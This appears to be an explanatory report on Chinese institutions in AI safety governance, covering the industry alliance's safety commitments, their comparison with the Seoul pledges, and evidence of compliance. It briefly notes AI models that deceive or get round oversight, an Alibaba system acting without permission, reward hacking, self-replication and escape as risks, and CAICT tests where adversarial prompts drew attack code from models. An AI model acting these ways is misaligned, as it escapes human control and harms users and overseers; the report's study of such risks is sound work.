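# Chinese institutions and forums in international AI safety governance

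## Which Chinese bodies deal with AI safety, and how do they relate to the state?

China takes part in international work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety through an industry alliance, a network of research institutes that presents itself as the country's AI safety institute, technical standards committees, and yearly conferences in Shanghai and Wuzhen. Since July 2026, it has also worked through an intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty. Nearly all these bodies have a sponsor in the Chinese government or the Communist Party. They produce pledges, standards, test results and declarations, while China's binding rules on AI come from the ministries and Party offices above them.

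### Frontier AI, loss of control and the word anquan

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the international debate concerns the very large harms such models might do, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Another worry is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the evidence for these risks inconclusive but growing, and cited developers' own reports of models that used deception to reach a goal or got round human oversight.

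In November 2023, China and 28 other parties signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes there, which are state-backed bodies that study and test advanced models. Companies have also made public commitments, which are voluntary and not legally enforceable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to define levels of risk that would trigger protective action. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time, and the Chinese industry alliance later collected similar promises in China.

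The central term in Chinese documents on AI safety is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and security concerns attack. In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also covers protecting the political order. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and their choice can change what a document seems to be about.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI that came into force in November 2025. Its Chinese drafters used "basic security requirements" in the English title. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" instead because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not sabotage. The newsletter ChinaTalk chose "content security"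 in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. The standard's appendix lists 31 risks but omits loss of control, although readers who see "safety" in the title will expect rules about malfunction. The list begins with content that violates socialist core values, starting with incitement to subvert state power, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights.

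Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, tested this in practice by asking three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two of them, from Zhipu and DeepSeek, recommended no programmes and gave only statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures. Sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard classify such preservation efforts as "undermining national unity".

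*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", depending on the context. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) concluded that the Party had large threats to public safety in mind, because the clause follows food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, while a separate part of the document deals with AI-generated content. Which threats it meant remained unclear. Where the context does not show which meaning is intended, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

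### Who does what in the party-state

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the best outside account of the Chinese AI bureaucracy. He wrote it after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. He warns that foreigners can see little of the disputes over authority inside the system and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the AI regulator. It began by managing internet content, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI grew out of that work. It runs the compulsory registration and pre-release testing of AI models. For years it tested mostly for political content. Sheehan reports that in roughly the last two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. The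 CAC is close to the top leadership because it also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the use of AI in factories and other businesses. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and institutes under it do much of the technical work behind them.

The role of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, is harder to pin down. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Chinese developers looked badly behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. It never said so in public, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works. The signatures on regulations offer some evidence of the NDRC's role. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) points out that the NDRC signed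 the July 2023 generative AI rules second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and that Chinese officials treat this order as a measure of influence. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which Trivium China, a consultancy, described as groundwork for the first dedicated policy in that field.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad, and its arms control department coordinates AI matters within the ministry. The ministry led China's delegation to talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical specialists to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled. In Sheehan's view, the difficulty is more general, because the people best placed to deal with foreigners often have little power in China, while those with power often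 have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them.

### The bodies and their sponsors

The bodies that foreign participants meet sit below these organs. Sheehan puts the standards committee TC260 and the World Internet Conference under the CAC, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank, under MIIT. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) has broader sponsorship. *The Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance Initiated by HIT is Established* (Liu, 2018) lists the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC, the science ministry, two national academies and the Shanghai government as sponsors of the 2018 WAIC.

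| Body | Founded | Sponsor | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | 2017 | MIIT, through CAICT | Technical specifications, benchmarks, company pledges |
| CAICT | 1957 (present name since 2014) | MIIT | Research reports, model tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | 2025 | Reportedly the NDRC | Representation abroad, policy advice |
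| TC260 | 2002 | CAC, within the national standards system | Standards, risk frameworks |
| WAIC | 2018 | Central ministries and Shanghai | Yearly conference, declarations |
| World Internet Conference | 2014 | CAC | Yearly conference in Wuzhen, reports |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 2026 | Member governments, by treaty | Cooperation between states |

Of these bodies, CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions, has the least certain sponsor. Singer and colleagues could only suggest in 2025 that the NDRC sponsored it. People Sheehan spoke to have since told him the same, but CnAISDA is not formally part of the government.

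The table also makes the bodies look more separate than they are. CAICT manages the AIIA and belongs to CnAISDA. Its 2025 report on AI safety and security governance had four authors, who came from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A foreign visitor who counts endorsements from several Chinese organisations may therefore be counting some of the same people twice.

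### How an industry association differs from a trade body

Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, trace the AIIA to a group of institutions led by the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the science ministry, which wanted it to help carry out the national AI plan of 2017. An NDRC deputy director spoke at the inauguration that October (Cheng 2017, *China calls for AI alliance*). Luong and Arnold write that a government sponsor usually founds a Chinese industry alliance, helps to finance it and supervises its decisions. In Europe or the United States, by contrast, companies typically set up a trade association themselves, pay for it, choose its officers and use it to lobby the government.

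Companies made up 511 of the 567 alliance members that Luong and Arnold could identify in March 2020, but the state had a larger share of the senior positions. State-owned enterprises and government bodies were nearly half of the vice-chairs, compared with 19 per cent of ordinary board members and 9 per cent of rank-and-file members. The alliance also helped distribute public money. A start-up that won its medical AI contest in 2018 received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund.

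Those membership figures are old, but people with ties to the state were still prominent at the alliance's plenary meeting on 3 February 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, describes the meeting in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of MIIT, chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a senior figure from the state-owned operator China Mobile is a vice-chair. Gan Xiaobin, a serving MIIT official, presented the ministry's priorities, including stronger industry self-regulation. CAICT's president set out the alliance's tasks for the year, and the vice-president of CAICT's AI research institute hosted the opening.

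The offices that officials hold are better evidence of the alliance's ties to the state than their speeches, since officials speak at trade associations everywhere. Its secretariat, which prepares meetings and drafts documents between them, is based at a think tank that answers to MIIT. When the alliance calls for self-regulation, it is repeating a request from the ministry that oversees it. The alliance has grown to 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, and it published 58 technical specifications in 2025. Safety is one of its many lines of work, and the groups it added that year dealt with agriculture, smart ports and AI application services.

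### Where companies and scholars have room

Even so, the members do more than carry out orders. The clearest case is the regulation of generative AI in 2023. The CAC's April draft would have required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, which nobody could have done. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for much the same changes. The final July text adopted many of the suggestions. Conditions favoured the critics, because growth was weak and the leadership wanted Chinese models to catch up. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a rule gets softened than of whether outsiders could get one tightened.

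Scholars probably have a stronger voice in Chinese AI policy than technology executives do. Sheehan observes that executives dominate the public argument over AI policy in the United States, whereas in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and ministries consult them on drafts. CnAISDA exists partly because a group of well-connected scientists and policy experts pressed for a Chinese safety institute during 2024, while parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. Law professors have also drafted complete AI laws, which have no legal force, though The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* treats them as a guide to academic thinking on future legislation.

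Companies also help draft standards, though people disagree about how much influence this gives them. The drafters of the generative AI standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. One can see the companies' participation as influence, while Colville sees a Party-led project that requires industry's active help. Both can be true, since a company may make a requirement more workable without being able to question its purpose.

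Firms' commercial choices follow the market at least as much as the government's plan. Luong and Arnold found that the largest group of AI-focused AIIA members, 45 out of 158, sold business solutions such as consulting and marketing tools, which were not on the government's list of target products. Firms may have less freedom now. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its potential investors, and some employees handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan suspect that companies that once set their own frontier safety policies will now hesitate to depart from what the Party seems to want.

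### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Chinese bodies addressing an international audience most often build on the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short and general text. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering for China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador asked the United Nations to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

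The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", where "security" is again *anquan*. It proposes testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The science ministry's expert committee had used nearly the same words in 2021, but that was non-binding guidance from one ministry, while the 2023 initiative had the backing of the top leadership.

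Much of the rest of the Initiative concerns power between states. It states that providers of AI must respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This wording fits the American controls on chip exports to China, though the Initiative does not name them. It also calls for a greater say and more help for developing countries, and supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It sets no deadlines, commits no money and includes no way to check compliance.

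Chinese officials began using the Initiative at once. SESEC reported that a CAC director told a TC260 meeting in November 2023 to treat it as a guiding framework for standards and to promote it at major events. When CnAISDA presented itself in Paris in February 2025, its founding appeal repeated the Initiative's formula of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" and likewise put the United Nations at the centre. It went further than the Initiative by calling for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence.

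## What have Chinese AI companies promised through their industry alliance?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed six safety commitments that CAICT had drafted through the AIIA. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits. Unlike developers at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, they did not promise to stop if a model proved too dangerous. CAICT and CnAISDA did not add this promise when they published a new version of the Chinese text in July 2025. The companies have also not promised the early-warning thresholds that CnAISDA called for in Paris.

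### The joint pledge of 2019

The alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline on 31 May 2019, long before large language models became a public concern, and gave its members and the public a month to comment. The full text, in New America's *Translation* (2019), has 18 short articles. Many state principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Under the more practical articles, companies would build ethical review into their work, help write standards, retrain people whose jobs AI had replaced, and look for ways to insure against the harm that AI might cause.

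Article 5 is the most relevant to today's debate about frontier AI. Under it, developers would assess a system's risks throughout its life and make sure that people could supervise it and take over promptly, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". In 2019 the drafters were probably thinking of automated systems that malfunction, since few people in industry then worried about models that resist their operators. Even so, the alliance's later texts contain no promise about human control as direct as this one.

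The pledge had little force of its own. It set no penalties, the alliance kept the right to interpret it, and New America could not tell whether all members would sign a final version. Any influence it had probably came through regulation. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the pledge and to recommendations that AIIA working groups made in 2019 and 2020 under CAICT officials. The draft pledge mentions neither technology, so the working groups' recommendations may have mattered more. If Singer is right, the alliance's voluntary texts deserve attention as possible early drafts of binding rules.

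### A safety committee with a thin public record

CAICT began setting up a safety governance committee within the alliance in December 2023, according to its 2024 report on how companies should manage AI risk (*人工智能风险治理报告*). CAICT used the verb 筹建, which means to prepare or organise the founding of something, so the committee may not have been fully formed at that point. CAICT released an "AI risk management system" at the same time.

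CAICT names no chair, members or working groups for the committee in that passage. Its next yearly report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), describes the alliance's safety commitments and model tests but doesn't mention the committee.

The China Cyberspace Security Association, a separate body from the AIIA, has its own committee on AI security governance. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that this committee began with 58 organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That list does not show who sits on the AIIA's committee, whose own membership list is missing.

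The alliance's testing work is much better documented. In April 2024 CAICT used the alliance to launch the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for large models. It contained more than 500,000 test inputs on content safety, covering prohibited content, information leaks and social ethics, and more than 80 templates for prompts that try to trick a model into misbehaving. By January 2026 CAICT counted more than a million test items and over 30 participating organisations.

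These tests first covered what a model might say or reveal. Version 2.0 of the benchmark added a separate category for frontier risks, and SESEC lists that version among the results the alliance presented at its February 2026 plenary. In the benchmark, "red lines" (红线) are limits on a model's content, whereas in the international debate a red line is usually a dangerous capability or behaviour that no AI system should have.

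### The six commitments of December 2024

In its 2024 report, CAICT argued for voluntary promises on the grounds that legislation tends to lag behind technology, governments struggle to police open models that have crossed borders, and companies hold the resources needed to manage risk. It wanted industry rules to supplement government supervision, not replace it.

The companies signed on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation that follows and takes part in Chinese AI safety work. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an English version of the text under another translation of the AIIA's name, ends with the list of signatories. It includes the following companies:

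- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance.
- Newer model developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.
- Older AI companies: Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.
- Security and telecoms: 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

Anyone searching that list for DeepSeek will find it as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. MiniMax appears as "Shanghai Xiyu".

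**Internal organisation.** Under Commitment I, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and form a specialised team to assess risks. It also promises to manage risks throughout development and deployment, set out how it will identify and reduce them, and take "appropriate" precautions with open-source releases. Each company defines its own "realistic safety risk baselines", though the Chinese phrase translated as "realistic", 符合实际需求, is closer to "that meet practical needs". The text does not specify what the baselines should cover or what follows if a model fails to meet them.

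Commitment II covers red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies promise to do this before they release or update a model. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are ordinary commercial uses. A company could keep this promise without checking whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and without letting outsiders run a test or see the results.

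Commitment III, on data security, is more specific. Companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt material in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and prevent models from disclosing business secrets or users' private information.

**Infrastructure.** In Commitment IV, the companies promise to monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems and to carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). They also promise to prepare emergency procedures, assign responsibilities in advance, and make improvements after an incident. They promise to report vulnerabilities, without specifying to whom.

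Commitment V, on transparency, covers what a company tells others about its safety measures and about a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. Companies also promise to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. A company could therefore claim to have complied whether it published detailed test results or only added a paragraph to its terms of service.

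In Commitment VI, on frontier research, the companies promise to study risks in new applications, particularly agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. It lists the risks as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last phrase is the closest the signatories come to mentioning loss of control. They promise to research the problem and share their findings, which is weaker than promising to keep their own models controllable.

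Signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but no particular body is responsible for checking on them and there is no penalty for breaking a promise. Singer nevertheless thinks the industry ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. CAICT also followed up quickly, asking each company to provide details of its safety work by 15 March 2025. This kind of pressure may have some effect without a legal penalty, depending on how much detail CAICT wants and whether it publishes the answers.

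### How they compare with the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, initially joined the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, based on their shared structure and sometimes identical wording. He sees this as part of a pattern in which Chinese officials establish a Chinese basis for an international idea before moving closer to it abroad. His other example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced just before the Bletchley summit.

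| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal organisation | Structures for managing frontier risks | A named leader and a specialised safety team |
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority for general abilities and commercial uses |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for severe risks | "Realistic" baselines chosen by each company |
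| If the risk stays too high | No development or deployment | No provision |
| Disclosure | A published safety framework, capabilities and limits | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Encryption, access controls, penetration tests and incident response |
| Open-source models | No specific provision | "Appropriate" safety measures |

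The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models. The provision on open models is especially relevant because several of the best-known Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. The provision is also vague, and a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

The most important difference concerns thresholds. A threshold in the Seoul sense is the level of severe risk that a developer decides in advance it would refuse to accept, such as a model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer then tests its models for signs of that risk and adds safeguards where it finds them. If the safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it does not go ahead. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* summarises this last step as a promise not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks cannot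 be sufficiently mitigated.

Companies that signed the Chinese commitments also promised to test models and reduce risks. But they did not agree on any test result that would require them to stop, or promise to set one for themselves. A company could use the baselines in Commitment I for this purpose if it defined them strictly, though nothing requires it to.

The text that companies signed did not include a stopping rule, although CAICT knew how one works and thought it sensible. In its report of the same month, CAICT described how the Seoul signatories would set "risk thresholds" and pause development and deployment when the risk was too great. It also advised organisations to consider postponing or cancelling deployment if they faced a high-priority risk that they could not soon reduce. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT later asked the Chinese signatories about their practices, it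 referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two of the best-known attempts to tie a developer's decisions to levels of risk.

Singer argues that the government wants AI to strengthen the economy and is wary of seeming to overregulate after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, so red lines could look too restrictive. This interpretation is plausible, particularly since the ministry behind the alliance is responsible for promoting AI in industry, but CAICT has not publicly explained the omission.

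The Seoul promise has weaknesses too. Companies choose their own thresholds and can set them so high that no model is likely to reach them. They also judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. But MLex (2025) notes that signatories undertook to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess risks and in what circumstances they might not deploy a model. This makes the promise more useful than a baseline that a company keeps to itself, because outsiders can compare a published threshold with what the company later does.

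Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both the Seoul commitments and the AIIA's. Zhipu was already on the Seoul list when MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Singer had hoped that Paris would bring in many more Chinese companies, and he reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached some before the 2024 summit. By September 2025 CAICT counted 20 Seoul signatories, which matches the original 16 plus MiniMax, 01.AI and the two American companies that joined with them. So Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent had still made only the Chinese promises, which don't specify a point at which a company would stop.

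### What the 2025 framework changed

Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president and the alliance's secretary-general, presented the new text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government-affiliated think tank, joined him. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost word for word, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh.

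In the new Commitment VI, companies make a general promise to prevent safety and security risks "in frontier fields". More specifically, they promise to do more to assess how people might abuse AI systems in these fields, and to guard against abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The drafters defined neither phrase. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) contrasts this with Yu's explicit warning at the same session that advanced AI could contribute to the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

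The same revision removed mentions of agents and embodied AI, as Concordia AI points out, along with the "uncontrollable elements" that companies had promised to study in 2024. The framework is therefore slightly stronger than its predecessor on misuse but weaker on loss of control. CAICT's announcement describes the change only as an addition on frontier risk and gives no reason for the deletions. The drafters may have wanted to shorten the clause or to avoid casting doubt on products that the government is promoting, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

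Under Commitment VII, on international cooperation, companies would take part in international discussions and share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They would also support public education and skills training to narrow the gap between people and countries with access to AI and those without. The commitment does not cover joint tests with foreign developers, warnings to other countries about a dangerous incident, or common thresholds.

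The English version also shows an effort to address foreign readers. It translates *anquan* as "security and safety" in the title and much of the text, whereas the 2024 translation often used only "safety" for the same Chinese word. The Chinese text describes self-discipline as essential for winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English text refers to the trust of "the international community".

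### Who signed, and whether DeepSeek dropped out

Companies made the 2024 commitments in their own names. The 2025 framework says that the members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" it, and CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. Most of the framework's promises, such as forming a safety team "within the enterprise", still make sense only for a company, but CAICT published the full text without a list of company signatories.

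Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that DeepSeek had signed the original commitments in 2024 but was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader commenting under the article called this highly misleading, saying that the second round was a framework for later work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original commitments.

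CAICT's documents support the unnamed reader's central point, though such a reader's word would not normally outweigh that of three specialists. In January 2026 CAICT reported that 22 companies had signed the December 2024 commitments. It described the framework separately, without giving a number of signatories. The figure of 22 also fits what Concordia AI found on the alliance's website in July 2025, when Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE had joined the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek. If all 17 were still on the list, DeepSeek had not withdrawn.

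Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as part of an update to the commitments, which may explain some of the confusion. CAICT also said it would work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice, but did not make clear whether they would have to sign again. On this evidence, DeepSeek signed in 2024 and remained a signatory, and its absence from the 2025 text does not set it apart. DeepSeek has no recorded signature under the new clauses, so the evidence does not establish what it thinks of them. The further claim that DeepSeek was among the companies that reported on their practices concerns whether companies kept their promises.

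The companies missing from the list of 22 signatories may matter more than the argument about DeepSeek. Moonshot is not a signatory, although according to Singer it had by January 2025 released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. The five companies that joined in 2025 make phones and telecoms equipment or sell cybersecurity products, so they added little to the list's coverage of frontier developers.

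The number of signatories did not grow between July 2025 and January 2026. At the alliance's plenary in February 2026, members announced a new joint initiative on green AI, which SESEC describes as covering energy-saving computing infrastructure and sustainable hardware and software. They did not issue a third version of the safety commitments at the plenary.

### What the scientific associations asked for in 2026

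The most explicit recent Chinese statement on loss of control came from scientists' associations. On 14 April 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella organisation for the country's scientific societies, released an AI governance initiative it had organised with 16 bodies. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) describes these bodies as Chinese associations. Thirteen are national societies, including those for computing, automation, cryptography and AI. The other three have an international remit and cover digital mapping of the Earth, robotics and intelligent manufacturing.

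They want safety to be a minimum requirement for research, so that AI "always remains under human control". The full text in NetEase's *《全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议》正式发布* lists immediate risks such as disinformation, leaks of private data and the manipulation of models, and names "loss of control, self-replication, and autonomous escape" as potential systemic risks. Self-replication means an AI system makes working copies of itself, and escape means it gets out of the environment its operators use to contain it. None of these terms appears in either version of the companies' commitments.

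The associations direct their proposals at research institutions. They call for standard procedures for ethical review, joint research on safety, and work on systems to monitor risks and give early warning. Journals would check the ethics of the work they publish. Much of the text concerns relations between countries and repeats themes from the Global AI Governance Initiative.

Little in the initiative applies to companies that build AI. Their researchers might be affected if a society they belong to adopted stricter rules, or if a journal asked more questions about a paper. But the initiative contains no separate duties for developers and no test that a company should run before releasing a model. The associations also don't say at what point anyone should stop. They may have found it easier to name loss of control because they weren't making promises about their own products.

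## Have the companies done what they promised?

By July 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not published how much risk they would accept from their models. Two developers became more careful later that summer and autumn. Zhipu delayed the full release of a model whose hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. Moonshot, which is not a signatory, removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training data.

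### What would count as evidence

The alliance's commitments are so loosely worded that almost any company could claim to have kept them. A fair test needs evidence that outsiders can check, and the same test should apply to Chinese and Western companies.

| Promise | Public evidence that a company kept it |
|---|---|
| Set risk baselines and manage risks throughout a model's life | A published framework that names the risks, the limits and what the company does at each limit |
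| Red-team models before releasing or updating them | Test results on severe risks, published by the time of release |
| Name a responsible leader and form a safety team | The leader's name and the team's size and powers |
| Accept the oversight of stakeholders | Tests by outsiders who are free to publish what they find |

Only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish a framework, because they also signed the Seoul commitments. The other companies signed only the Chinese commitments, which a private document could satisfy. So if Zhipu has no public framework, it has not kept its promise, but DeepSeek may have kept its promise without publishing one.

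A company may be doing the safety work it promised without publishing anything about it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has experts grade leading developers twice a year, relies mainly on public information. The institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure.

### Frameworks and safety teams

The July 2026 index found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and the Future of Life Institute had found none in late 2025. By July 2026, Zhipu had had more than two years to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluator METR, covers 12 companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Elmgren and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it signed.

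**Zhipu**, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has disclosed the most about its internal arrangements. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety, divided among teams for evaluation, safety and post-training (the stage that shapes how a trained model responds). It preferred not to say what each team did. Zhipu also reported a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but the threshold itself is not public.

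Reporting to the government rather than the public fits the Chinese system. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who heads a university institute for AI governance. According to the interview, Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Reviewers for the safety index criticized companies that leave the matter to regulators, calling that strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

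**Alibaba** divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. The index's reviewers found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. They also recorded an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and judged that the company handled it properly. Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey.

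**DeepSeek** did not answer it either. The reader who defended DeepSeek in the argument over the 2025 framework said the company had reported on how it was carrying out its original commitments. That is plausible, since CAICT had asked every signatory for such details, but outsiders would need to read the report to compare it with the company's conduct. Public evidence is better on the promise to study frontier risks and share the findings. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

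**ByteDance**, whose subsidiary Volcano Engine signed the commitments, formed a new top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department grew out of a data team, and most of its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Naming a leader counts towards the promise on internal organisation, but TechNode doesn't mention testing models for dangerous abilities or any power to delay a release.

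Much less is known about Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, because the safety index does not grade them. None of them is on METR's list of companies with a published policy.

### What CAICT tests, and whose results it names

CAICT also tests the signatories' models. These tests are a more useful check than company reports because they do not rely on the companies' own accounts. But CAICT answers to the ministry that promotes the industry, and it decides which results to publish.

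CAICT's benchmark update of May 2025 covered only hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI reported that all 15 models tested did this more than 10 per cent of the time. Ding took the update as a sign that CAICT had narrowed its benchmark, but later corrected himself because he had missed a much more serious set of tests on models that write code.

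CAICT ran those tests in July 2025 on 15 open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results that November. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and checked whether the models would help with cyberattacks. They asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code.

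CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. When the models wrote code from a description, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced tricks to get round their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7 per cent of malicious rewriting tasks.

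These are poor results for three companies that had promised to red-team their models before release. Some of the models may have predated the promise. For the others, either the companies' own tests missed the problem or the companies released the models anyway. All 15 models were open, so CAICT could have downloaded them without the developers' help. Its tests show how the models behaved after release, but not what the companies had checked beforehand.

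CAICT identified the three companies but withheld the names behind most individual results, so a customer choosing among Alibaba's nine models could not use the ratings to avoid a dangerous one. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, produced harmful content 200 per cent more often under adversarial prompting. It did name DeepSeek's R1. In a joint test with Ant, it found that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk".

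For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme covers models, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. ChinAI lists the safety of coding models among the planned tests. Registration gives companies more control than in 2025, because those that expect to do badly can stay away. If they do, the public would learn little from the certificates about the models that most need testing.

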